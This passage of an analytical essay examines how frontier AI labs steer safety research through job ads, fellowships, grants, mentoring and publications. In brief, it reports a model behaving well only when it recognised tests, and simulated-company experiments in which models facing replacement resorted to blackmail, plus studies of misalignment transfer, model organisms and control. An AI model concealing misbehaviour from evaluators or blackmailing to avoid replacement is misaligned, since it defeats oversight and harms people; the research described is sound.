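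The team corrected that impression before the end of the month. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* appeared on 23 February. The next day, while applications for the general posts were still open, the team advertised for a new applied interpretability group and said it had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders because of "some disappointing recent results". Smith and colleagues published their detailed results a month later, so job applicants heard about the decision before most of the evidence for it was public. A lab that wanted to keep recruiting on the strength of a fading agenda would have waited to announce the decision.

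The new group would use models' internal activity to make Google's products safer. Recruits would spend about half their time on new research and half on applying existing methods. They would use probes wherever these worked better than autoencoders, and would look for a different problem if changing the model's instructions worked better still. At first the group would consist of one recruit and Arthur Conmy, one of Smith's co-authors. According to the advertisement, the job would probably not suit people who strongly valued autonomy and had unusual research ideas, although freedom had been the main attraction in 2022.

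The advertisement also claimed that probes could be useful right away. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes". By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar had reported that the team had helped to put probes into the defences Google uses against misuse. This is the team's own account, but the job seems to have largely matched its description.

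### "We call on people to join us"

On 1 December 2025 Nanda's group published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which drew on its experience to advise the whole field. The group had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, and proposed that researchers instead start from a problem that matters for making AGI safe. They should then find a "proxy task", a related task on today's models with a measurable result, and try the simplest methods on it first. Researchers could still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for an objective test of whether they had found anything.

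The group's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user. To make the model less aware of being tested, they subtracted the difference from its activity during the tests, and it then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders had not produced a better way to do this. Nanda's group noted that the difference might also have included something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused some of the misbehaviour, but the group doubted that this had happened.

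The next day, in a conference talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. He thought sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations when researchers did not know what they were looking for, but worse than simple methods when they did know.

When the group wrote "we call on people to join us", it was inviting researchers in companies and universities to adopt its approach. The call to action at the end asks readers to choose their next project differently and does not mention any vacancies. It could still help with hiring, because researchers who took the advice would gain experience in the kind of work that Nanda's group now did. The group told interpretability researchers that their skills transferred well to other safety problems, such as finding out why a model had misbehaved. OpenAI had said something similar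 to machine learning experts in 2023, and Anthropic had done so to software engineers in 2024.

### Two ways to read the retreat

A lab that mainly wanted to promote an agenda would have had little reason to say that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders. They were popular, and the group had already released a large set of them, called Gemma Scope, for outsiders to use. By saying this, the group made its own release look less valuable and told some potential recruits that their speciality mattered less than they had hoped. It also argued that researchers do too much curiosity-driven basic science because many of them find it most appealing, which a lab that chose its agendas to please applicants would be unlikely to say.

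However, when the group gave up one agenda, it immediately had another to promote, which it announced in a job advertisement. Many good researchers would want to join a team that admits its mistakes. Google DeepMind may also have gained by distinguishing itself from Anthropic, which was the lab best known for sparse autoencoders. A lab that follows Anthropic's agenda gives recruits little reason to choose it over Anthropic.

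The negative results are the best explanation for why the group changed course. It had those results before it advertised the new direction, and they came from tests that sparse autoencoders could have passed. The first vacancies were also for a team that would start with two people, and filling so small a team is a weak reason to reorganise a research programme. Hiring may help to explain why the group announced the change so widely.

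Nanda's group also raised, and denied, the suspicion that it was only trying to prove itself useful to Google. It pointed out that people outside the AI companies, including Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for a similar approach. The denial is weak evidence by itself, but the outsiders had no need to impress Google. The change of approach was also only partial. Three weeks after calling for it, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, which gave outside researchers a new set of sparse autoencoders and related tools.

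### Whether the field had followed a few people

A commenter on the December post, apparently Dan Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for writing it, because "most people pivot quietly". He blamed the old approach's long dominance on a "genius worship culture", particularly around Chris Olah, whom he described as a close friend of the inner circle. He thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and said he had left interpretability out of an earlier survey of safety problems because of his doubts.

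Many readers disagreed with him, which surprised him. One replied that hero worship is a fault of society in general, and that admiring people can be healthy motivation. Another argued that some people's work matters far more than others', so a community is right to give those people special attention, though it can overvalue theory and neglect simple methods that work.

These replies defend admiration in general, but they do not show whether researchers took up sparse autoencoders because Olah's team had. The history of Nanda's group is consistent with both some deference and a reasonable bet. The group worked on the method for months using measures that it later found hard to interpret, which suggests deference. But Nanda had checked Anthropic's early results himself, and Smith and colleagues thought the best justification for the field's large investment had been the hope that the method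 would transform the rest of interpretability. That possibility was hard to rule out without trying the method. The commenter's doubts have held up well so far, though anyone who doubts a whole field will be right about most of its failures.

Researchers could follow Nanda's group away from sparse autoencoders just as uncritically. In the applied interpretability advertisement, the team told recruits that its close ties to other researchers meant it could "reprioritise some of the community's work". Shah and Farquhar believe its change of direction "significantly influenced" interpretability research elsewhere. The field was working as it should if people left because they found Smith and colleagues' experiments convincing, but if they left because a prominent lab had, they were still deferring, though to someone else.

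Some well-known researchers did not follow DeepMind's change of course. Four days after the December post, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he described as his personal opinion. He argued that people who do not know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working, and that future systems will probably be very different from today's. He also thought researchers could measure their progress towards this goal. In 2022, researchers had needed over two dozen of a model's attention heads, with more than 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team could now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

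The comparison is not quite fair, because Gao's team trained new models that were easier to understand, while the 2022 researchers had explained an existing one. Gao acknowledged this and accepted that the method itself could not scale to frontier models. One commenter objected that complete understanding was probably impossible, because no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind, but still wanted such work to continue. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) took a middle position, arguing that the pragmatic and ambitious camps had each missed something.

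David Bau, who runs an academic research group, used the example of Galileo in his essay *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He wrote that after Venetian glassmakers had learned to make spectacles, a very practical invention, Galileo pointed a telescope at the sky, where there was nothing useful to see, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was already working on the great questions of astronomy and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised his essay. The revised example is close to Nanda's recommendation to explore freely but begin somewhere promising.

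The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that choosing projects by expected impact would steer people away from the most important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps, and that work on monitoring and control could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo later clarified that his harshest criticism was of work intended mainly to influence politics, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled.

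Researchers at competing labs also helped one another with these essays. Bau and several Anthropic interpretability researchers, including Jack Lindsey, commented on drafts of the December post, and Gao thanked Lindsey and Nanda for comments on his reply. They would have had little reason to help if they had seen the essays mainly as competing job advertisements.

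## Compute, grants and fellowships

A student may find a lab's case for a research agenda convincing but still be unable to work on that agenda. Researchers can study some alignment questions with a single computer chip, but others require access to a model that its developer keeps private.

### One chip or a frontier model

Grokking, one of the projects that DeepMind's Alignment Team described to applicants in 2022, takes little compute to study. A researcher can train a tiny network to add on a clock face with 100 hours, where 90 plus 20 makes 10. The network is trained on only some of the 10,000 possible sums. It memorises these first, and much later learns the rule that covers the rest.

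In 2023 DeepMind researchers explained this by comparing the weights that the two solutions need. Training penalises a network for having large weights. Memorising more sums takes more weight, whereas the rule for addition takes the same amount however many sums it covers. Suppose the penalty for memorising is 1 unit for every 100 sums and the penalty for the rule is always 30 units. With 2,000 training sums, the penalty for memorising is 20 units, so training favours memorising. With 5,000 it is 50 units, so training favours the rule, although the network takes longer to find it. If this explanation is right, a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising when researchers continue its training on few enough sums. The DeepMind researchers observed this in an experiment that anyone with one suitable chip can repeat.

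Outsiders would need Anthropic's help, not just money, to repeat its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The audit depended on recordings of the model's internal activity. Outsiders can pay to send Claude questions, but they can't make those recordings themselves because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. A university with a thousand chips could try the method on a model with public weights, which would help show whether the method works but would reveal nothing about Claude.

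Much useful work needs less compute than this. The Anthropic Fellows programme pays outsiders to do safety research for four months. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, the fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for compute, which is enough to run about eight powerful chips day and night if each rents for $2.50 an hour.

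In one project, fellows put 16 frontier models in a simulated company where each could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several labs behaved harmfully, including by blackmail. In another, a model that favoured owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after strict filtering, but only when both models had started from the same base model. The first project required only the models' answers, and the second only models that the researchers could train. A lack of private access therefore rules out fewer projects than applicants might think from the labs' advertisements.

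### DeepMind's rule for choosing projects

In February 2025 Rohin Shah told applicants that the research of Google DeepMind's safety team should meet at least one of two conditions. Either DeepMind would clearly want to use the work in practice at some point, or the work should exploit an advantage that a lab has, such as a great deal of compute, the weights of the best models or confidential knowledge of the research frontier.

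Shah had once thought the team should work on whatever seemed most important, since it hired very talented people. He still considered the team's explanation of grokking the best available, but he had come to think that plenty of important work met one of the two conditions, and that other work did not look "massively more important". Google's tools were also better suited to large experiments. Shah said they made everything "medium hard", from the normally easy to the normally impossible, so someone studying a tiny model could work faster without them.

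The rule makes sense for the team, but it can mislead everyone else about which topics matter most. Suppose a lab team and a university group each have time for one project. An audit of an unreleased model is worth 10 if the lab does it and nothing if the university tries, because the university has no access to the model. A theoretical project is worth 12 whoever does it. If the lab does the audit and the university does the theory, the total is 22. If they swap, it is 12. The lab should therefore choose the audit, even though the theory matters more. A university researcher who took the lab's choice as a ranking would look for something to audit, and nobody would do the theory.

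Applicants do try to infer such rankings. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes reading mentors' pages, "project after project", while applying for research posts, and sometimes guessing from them how senior researchers expect their work to help. Garg calls fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu". But a mentor's bet depends on the mentor's resources, and an applicant may have far fewer.

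Shah was open about the rule, but someone who reads only the team's papers can't tell that it influenced them. Staff preferences also influenced the papers, since researchers still mostly chose their own projects. Shah guessed that his own views accounted for about half of the team's priorities, but called the number completely made up.

According to Shah, the team was short of people rather than compute, so it had reason to favour experiments that use many chips per researcher. A student with a free summer and one chip has time but little compute, and should probably choose different experiments even if they agree with the team about everything else.

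Some of the team's ideas reach outsiders through mentoring. Around ten members did a substantial amount of mentoring, and over the previous year they supervised about 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Shah did not say how many later joined a lab. When a colleague wanted to do important work that met neither condition, Shah was more likely to suggest an outside collaboration or mentoring through MATS, a training fellowship for AI safety researchers. The projects the team supervises outside DeepMind may therefore be a better guide for a student than its internal ones.

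### Grants, fellowships and a "tasting menu"

OpenAI's Superalignment team began paying outsiders to work on its agenda in December 2023. *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million in grants, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. OpenAI first listed weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability and scalable oversight, all part of the team's own plan. It would also consider work on honesty, the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning, resistance to attack and evaluations. Applicants needed no alignment experience, and OpenAI told them the field had "lots of low-hanging fruit". It promised them an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

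At least half of the money came from Schmidt's side, according to *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's share was therefore at most $5 million, which is very little compared with a compute pledge worth perhaps $1 billion. The team had also planned more than $2 million in prizes, but moved that money into the grants, according to a note on the transcript of Collin Burns's talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. This probably gave the team more influence over what people studied, because a grant-maker chooses among proposals before the work begins, whereas anyone can try for a prize with a method that the judges would never have funded. Grants also suit newcomers better, since they may not be able to work unpaid in the hope of winning a prize.

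OpenAI disbanded the team five months later. In April 2026 it announced a Safety Fellowship (OpenAI, 2026), whose priorities include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. The fellowship is for work that matters for existing as well as future systems, while the 2023 grants were for aligning superhuman ones. Fellows get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, so they can't do research that requires looking inside an unreleased model.

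OpenAI publicised the fellowship on social media hours after The New Yorker published its investigation of Altman, which described the company's closure of safety teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) questions whether outside fellows can replace researchers inside the company. They can't do the same job, because they have no internal access and no say over releases. The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI launched the fellowship for publicity, since it can hardly have designed a five-month programme and arranged workspace within hours, although it may have known the article was coming and chosen the day accordingly.

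Anthropic's fellowship programme is the best documented. It began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, due to start in March 2025, on topics such as adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack), tests for dangerous capabilities and scalable oversight. It has since taken more than 200 fellows and added mechanistic interpretability, security, control, the welfare of AI models and "model organisms", which are models deliberately made misaligned for study. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose among them. Over 65 per cent of fellows have published work from their fellowship.

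Over 35 per cent of past fellows later joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety. If that share applies to 200 people, the programme has supplied at least 70 employees. In its advertisement, preserved in Hirebase's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellow*, the company asks for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", so it hopes to hire some of them.

Hiring is less clearly the main purpose of Anthropic's fellowship. A fellow in the United States gets $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over four months, and another $60,000 for compute. If 35 per cent of fellows join, Anthropic spends roughly $360,000 per recruit, not counting its mentors' time. That would be a very expensive recruitment fee, even for a scientist on $350,000 a year or more. But Anthropic also gets research on its priorities, and it can watch candidates work for four months before deciding whether to hire them.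 By November 2026 it was also offering established technical leaders a similar paid residency of six weeks to six months, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

Anthropic has also advised outsiders on research without funding them. In January 2025 it published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, compiled from open problems its alignment researchers thought important. The researchers suggested work on control, scalable oversight, robustness, better measures of capability and alignment, and ways to make a model forget dangerous information. One idea was to watch for computations that look unusual for the model, since nobody can train a detector on a kind of failure they have not thought of. Another was to train models on easy problems, where people can be sure of the answers, and test them on hard ones.

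Anthropic called the result "a tasting menu" and said it was not a list of work the company was doing or supporting. It wanted progress on many of the topics because it lacked the capacity to pursue them itself. This makes the list more useful to outsiders than a record of Anthropic's own projects, but it does not rank the topics. For mechanistic interpretability, Anthropic mostly referred readers to another team's blog, so counting topics would badly underestimate the company's interest in it. Anthropic published the list as advice to the field but now also uses it in recruitment, sending fellowship applicants to it for "a fuller list of research areas we're interested in".

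| Programme | What outsiders get | How many later joined a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | $100,000 to $2 million per grant; for graduate students, $75,000 to live on and $75,000 for compute and research | No figure given |
| DeepMind staff's mentoring, about 2024 | Supervision for about 50 people | No figure given |
| Anthropic's recommendations, 2025 | Ideas only | Not applicable |
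| Anthropic Fellows, since 2025 | $3,850 a week in the US, about $15,000 a month for compute, a mentor | Over 35 per cent joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026–27 | A stipend, compute, model credits, a mentor | Still running |

### How MATS and 80,000 Hours came to supply the labs

Most people who want to work on AI safety meet the labs through a programme run by another organisation. MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and one of the best-known mentors is Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. MATS adjusts its training to what employers want, as good vocational programmes do. In 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others for MATS, to keep the programme meeting "the talent needs of safety teams". Because the labs have some of the largest safety teams, a programme that follows demand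 will tend to produce the people the labs are looking for.

Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that provides workspace for OpenAI's fellows, also runs the Astra Fellowship, with mentors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Constellation reports that over 80 per cent of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, but the figure does not show how many work at labs.

Not everyone who trains in safety ends up working on it. In a 2024 survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni of the earlier cohorts said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them were at Anthropic doing pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, though one combined it with alignment work. In a rough count of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, about 4.5 per cent were at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams. These numbers are small, but they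 don't measure what safety staff contribute to a lab's products or reputation.

80,000 Hours also helps frontier labs recruit, by listing their vacancies on its job board. It advises people who want their careers to do as much good as possible, and has long ranked the risks of AI among the most serious problems they could work on. In July 2024, two months after OpenAI's Superalignment team closed, Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, publicly asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI's jobs.

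Arnold argued that OpenAI had been reckless and manipulative and had failed to prioritise serious safety work, citing, for example, its pressure on departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. He accepted that some individuals might have good reasons to work there, but he objected when organisations concerned about AI routinely steered people towards OpenAI, which amounted to recruiting for it free of charge. He would have preferred 80,000 Hours to drop Anthropic's jobs as well, but thought the case for that was less clear.

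Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but said that a listing was a judgement about the job, not an endorsement of the employer. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to roles in information security and direct safety work. Barnes thought that even a reckless company should have good people protecting its models from theft, since a stolen model could be dangerous whoever had built it. He also thought that safety researchers at OpenAI could do important work, even if they had little political power there.

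Barnes's argument about security is hard to fault. His argument about safety research depends on whether the people hired can get what they need, which the Superalignment team could not, and applicants can't learn that from a job listing. A warning beside the listing would have helped them more than removing the listing, since anyone interested in OpenAI can find its jobs on its website. But a warning would not have fully addressed the concerns of Arnold, who also cared about whom the board was helping.

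### Why outsiders work on the labs' topics

An outside researcher might take up a lab's topic because the lab pays for it, a mentor there suggests it, it could lead to a job, or the researcher thinks the lab is right. The same person can have all four reasons, and the published evidence does little to separate them.

OpenAI's money cannot fully explain the interest in weak-to-strong generalisation. Anthropic included the topic in its recommendations eight months after OpenAI had closed the team that proposed it, and theorists were still analysing it later in 2025. However, OpenAI's grants may have funded some of those theorists, and Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic may partly explain Anthropic's interest. People outside the labs also teach topics that the labs favour. Mentors for Pivotal, a fellowship in London, have included one Google DeepMind researcher, but the mechanistic interpretability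 project in *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* came from the non-profit FAR AI, and two projects related to control and scheming came from Redwood Research.

The influence of mentors is easier to trace, because MATS builds it into the way it selects people. For its empirical track in summer 2026, MATS calculated each applicant's score as

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

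It then reduced the research score according to how far the applicant's experience was from the mentors' work. Directly relevant experience counted in full, adjacent experience at 85 per cent and distant experience at 60 per cent. An applicant who scored 80 on everything would keep a total of 80 if their experience was directly relevant, but if it was distant, their research score would fall to 48 and their total to 64. About 2,200 people applied to MATS that summer and about 120 got offers, so a 16-point gap could easily determine whether an applicant got one.

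Mentors have good reason to want someone who can start quickly. But the formula also gives students who hope to get in a reason to work on the mentors' topics beforehand, whether or not those topics seem the most important. Not all the mentors work at labs, so the formula spreads labs' topics only to the extent that lab staff take part.

People mentored by lab researchers can still go on to work elsewhere and criticize the methods they worked on. Nanda mentored Joseph Bloom, who wrote a widely used software package for sparse autoencoders and later helped supervise a paper about one of their flaws. According to an archived copy of the MATS website, Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

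Career prospects clearly affect which programmes people want to join. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post, puts MATS, the Anthropic Fellows programme and OpenAI's fellowship in its top tier, though its author calls the rankings "somewhat vibes based". When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 said it had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CVs, 24 that it had given them professional contacts and 21 that it had led to a reference from a mentor. Alumni who were doing well were more likely to respond, and the answers don't explain why people chose their research topics. The survey also implies that every respondent from one recent cohort was at a frontier lab, which is too implausible to use.

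Anthropic's 35 per cent figure has a similar weakness. The company asks for applicants who would like to work there, so some of those 70 or more people would probably have joined anyway. A programme's effect on whether people agree with the lab is just as hard to isolate, because people who already accept the lab's views are the most likely to apply.

MATS could learn more about its influence on research topics from its existing records. It ranks applicants by score and advances about 600 to the stage where mentors choose. Applicants just above the cutoff should be very similar to those just below it, except in their chance of a place. If those just above it were noticeably more likely to be working on the mentors' topics three years later, the programme would have changed what people study. To separate the effect of mentoring from that of money, a funder would also have to give some rejected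 applicants a stipend but no mentor.

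## What the labs publish, counted by topic

A lab's papers give some idea of what its researchers do, as distinct from the research it praises in essays and job advertisements. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, and examined what the companies stood to gain from each kind of work. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and hoped to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that the labs would do anyway.

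### Eighty papers from three labs

Delaney and colleagues included papers from January 2022 to July 2024 about building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They looked on the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each paper in the one category that fit best, usually after reading only the title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices. The last column of the table shows how they expected the labs' efforts to change over the next few years.

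| Topic | Papers | Share | Forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large decline |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large decline |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | No large decline |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large decline |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little new incentive |
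| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Little new incentive |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Little new incentive |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Some increase |

The four largest topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, but the largest combines very different kinds of work. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes chatbots more helpful and so easier to sell. It also includes debate between AI systems and the Superalignment team's experiments with weak models supervising stronger ones, neither of which was ready to use in a product. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the methods that would pay off soonest, but that topic's 39 per cent share of the papers doesn't show whether they did.

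### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for a company to research each topic. The research can improve the company's reputation for safety, which helps it attract customers and talented staff. It can help the company comply with regulations or prepare for new ones. It can also make the company's AI systems more useful.

Human feedback does well on all three. Interpretability is harder to explain, because few customers notice it and its commercial benefits are indirect. The prospect of regulation is not much help in predicting what a company will do, because it could push the company either way. A company that understands its models would have an advantage if the law required AI decisions to be explainable, but its progress might also encourage governments to pass such a law.

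Delaney and colleagues then suggest that impressive interpretability work "will be legible to technical AI talent, helping with hiring," meaning that engineers can recognise a good paper even if customers can't. They offer no evidence from recruits, but the suggestion fits Amodei's remark that interpretability often attracted people who joined Anthropic.

They also suggest that the interest in interpretability may instead come from Anthropic's particular values and history. Its founders had worked on the subject before they started the company. All three labs compete for much the same researchers, so all three should publish a good deal of interpretability research if hiring is the main reason. Most of the papers should come from Anthropic if its history is the main reason.

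Delaney and colleagues attribute "12 out of the 17 papers" on interpretability to Anthropic, but their heading and table give 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version, which they corrected because it wrongly left out some papers. If the correction added two interpretability papers and the 12 was right before then, Anthropic wrote between 12 and 14 of the 19, or 63 to 74 per cent.

Even that range may be too high. Commenting on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a LessWrong post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind listed interpretability work from his lab that was missing from the count: three papers, two blog posts he thought comparable to Anthropic's short "Circuit Updates", and two more papers that would qualify under a broad definition. Adding all seven would raise the total to 26 and lower Anthropic's share to between 46 and 54 per cent.

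Delaney replied that neither search had found the missing papers, and that adding them afterwards would treat the companies inconsistently. The team had counted Circuit Updates because Anthropic's website called them papers. This rule was reasonable, since nobody had looked for the other labs' missing work, but it favoured a company that used the word "paper" broadly. Anthropic still published far more than a third of the three labs' interpretability work, so its history probably matters. However, Conmy's list suggests more interest from Google DeepMind than the original count did, which makes an explanation that applies to both labs more plausible.

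### The forecast, two years later

Delaney and colleagues named three topics that labs had published little about and would probably not have much more reason to study in the future. They thought these topics might need outside funding to progress quickly.

One topic was model organisms, which are models deliberately made to be misaligned. Experiments on them bring a company no quick commercial benefit and might alarm the public or encourage regulation. They could also create a legal problem, because a company that has demonstrated a danger may look more negligent if an accident follows.

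Another was multi-agent safety, the study of what happens when AI systems interact. For example, a system might collude with the one it is supposed to supervise. If systems from several companies cause harm together, it may be hard to tell which company is to blame, so each has less reason to prevent it. The last was safety by design, the search for inherently safer alternatives to today's neural networks, perhaps with mathematical proofs of how they will behave. This work takes a long time and is unlikely to improve the products companies already sell.

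Delaney and colleagues' forecast was too pessimistic about model organisms. Anthropic has made them a topic of its fellowship programme and has used them to test its methods for auditing models. OpenAI has also published papers on emergent misalignment, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Delaney and colleagues allowed that Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered model organisms, might continue with them against its incentives, but OpenAI's work is harder to reconcile with their forecast.

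They seem to have been right about safety by design. None of the agendas that the three labs now promote most heavily would replace neural networks. A small exception is Google DeepMind's Causal Incentives Working Group, which still existed in 2025 and does the kind of theoretical work on agents that Delaney and colleagues placed in this category.

The evidence on multi-agent safety is mixed. A larger study, covering papers up to March 2025, found that companies had published very little on the safety of AI agents, whether alone or in groups. OpenAI has since advertised a job titled *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, and its safety fellowship includes the oversight of agents. The job and fellowship are only weak evidence against the forecast, because a company can make a single agent safer without studying how agents affect one another. A firm conclusion on all three topics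 would require applying the 2024 rules to everything the labs have published since.

Delaney and colleagues also correctly predicted more research on control, which had no papers in their count. Google DeepMind had a team working on it by 2025, and its July 2026 hiring post described control as a main part of its future work. But the three incentives they considered gave companies little more reason to study control than to study model organisms. They thought control research would do little for a company's public reputation, knew of no relevant regulation, and expected it to make systems more useful only by making some of them safe enough to deploy. One reader asked under Stein-Perlman's post why control was not on the list of neglected topics. Delaney and colleagues had expected labs to take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising, so they based this part of the forecast more on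 their judgement of the research than on their analysis of incentives.

The growth of research on model organisms could also reflect the values of the people at the labs, the most obvious factor the analysis left out. Delaney and colleagues noted that all three companies were founded partly out of concern about large-scale AI risks, but excluded values because they could not tell which topics these would favour. Researchers who worry about deceptive AI may want to study a deceptive model whatever it does for the company's reputation.

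Hiring is another possible explanation. Delaney and colleagues applied their point about technical talent to interpretability but not to model organisms, although a potential recruit can appreciate an experiment in which a model blackmails someone at least as easily as interpretability work.

They may also have been wrong to assume that companies would avoid evidence that encouraged regulation, since a lab that wants governments to take AI risks seriously would welcome it. The reader who asked about control objected instead that the effect on regulation depends on what researchers find. If researchers try hard to produce a misaligned model and fail, that suggests alignment is easier than people feared and weakens the case for new rules.

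Finally, the work may have become more useful. Labs can use misaligned models to check their safety tests, as the Superalignment team had planned to do. As real models began to misbehave more seriously, labs would have needed such checks more, even if what recruits wanted had not changed. The failed prediction fits all these explanations, so it cannot show that hiring was the missing incentive.

### Companies and universities

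*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares companies with universities, using a much larger sample. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities, including Stanford and MIT.

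Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations. The table shows some of the results for generative AI as a whole.

| Institution | Papers, by share of authors | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
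| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies but received about two thirds as many citations. The companies led by even more in safety research, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. A student who starts with the most cited safety papers will therefore mostly read work by a few companies that might later hire them.

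A few famous papers can change these totals greatly. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that they seem to have missed the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three quarters. Citations also measure attention rather than quality, and researchers may cite a company's paper because they use its product.

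The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did much more on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks after release, such as misinformation, persuasion, errors in medical settings and copyright violations. They found these words in only 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers. They blamed the low share on commercial incentives and an ideology that emphasises existential risk over present harms.

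But the figure for universities was only 6 per cent. University researchers have no chatbot to protect from bad publicity, so most of the neglect must have some other cause. Perhaps outsiders lack the data, since only the companies can see how millions of people use their products. The search also missed relevant papers. The search terms for medical research, for example, were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper about patients that used none of them would not be counted.

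Strauss and colleagues used an AI model to sort the safety papers into eight categories, but they name different models in different places. Each paper could belong to only one category, and some well-known work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users, ended up under alignment instead of risks after release. They did not search Meta's website. For Anthropic and OpenAI, they reused some of the data that Delaney and colleagues had collected, so the two studies are not independent.

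They also note that researchers constantly move between universities and companies. This complicates any comparison. When a lab hires a university's best alignment researchers, their next papers count for the lab, so its output shifts towards alignment even if nobody there has told anyone what to study.

### What the labs advertise

The largest count of safety vacancies groups them by skill rather than research topic. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers three years of postings from the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. AI companies asked for information security in 49 per cent of their 645 postings, software engineering in 39 per cent and research in 37 per cent. (A posting could list more than one skill.) Universities asked for research in 86 per cent of theirs.

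The publication count by Delaney and colleagues has no topic for information security, yet nearly half of these vacancies required it. The job board's policy explains part of the difference, because by July 2024 the board had limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Zurek also points out that companies fill many posts without advertising them on the board, and that one advertisement can lead to several hires.

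Job titles give a rough idea of the topics a lab hires for. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed three titles in interpretability, three on the team that tests for dangerous capabilities, two in alignment science, two in societal impacts and one in honesty. About 25 others were in safeguards and misuse, including jobs for engineers who build protections into products and analysts who investigate fraud or chemical weapons. At least two of the research titles, one in interpretability and the one in honesty, were only calls for expressions of interest.

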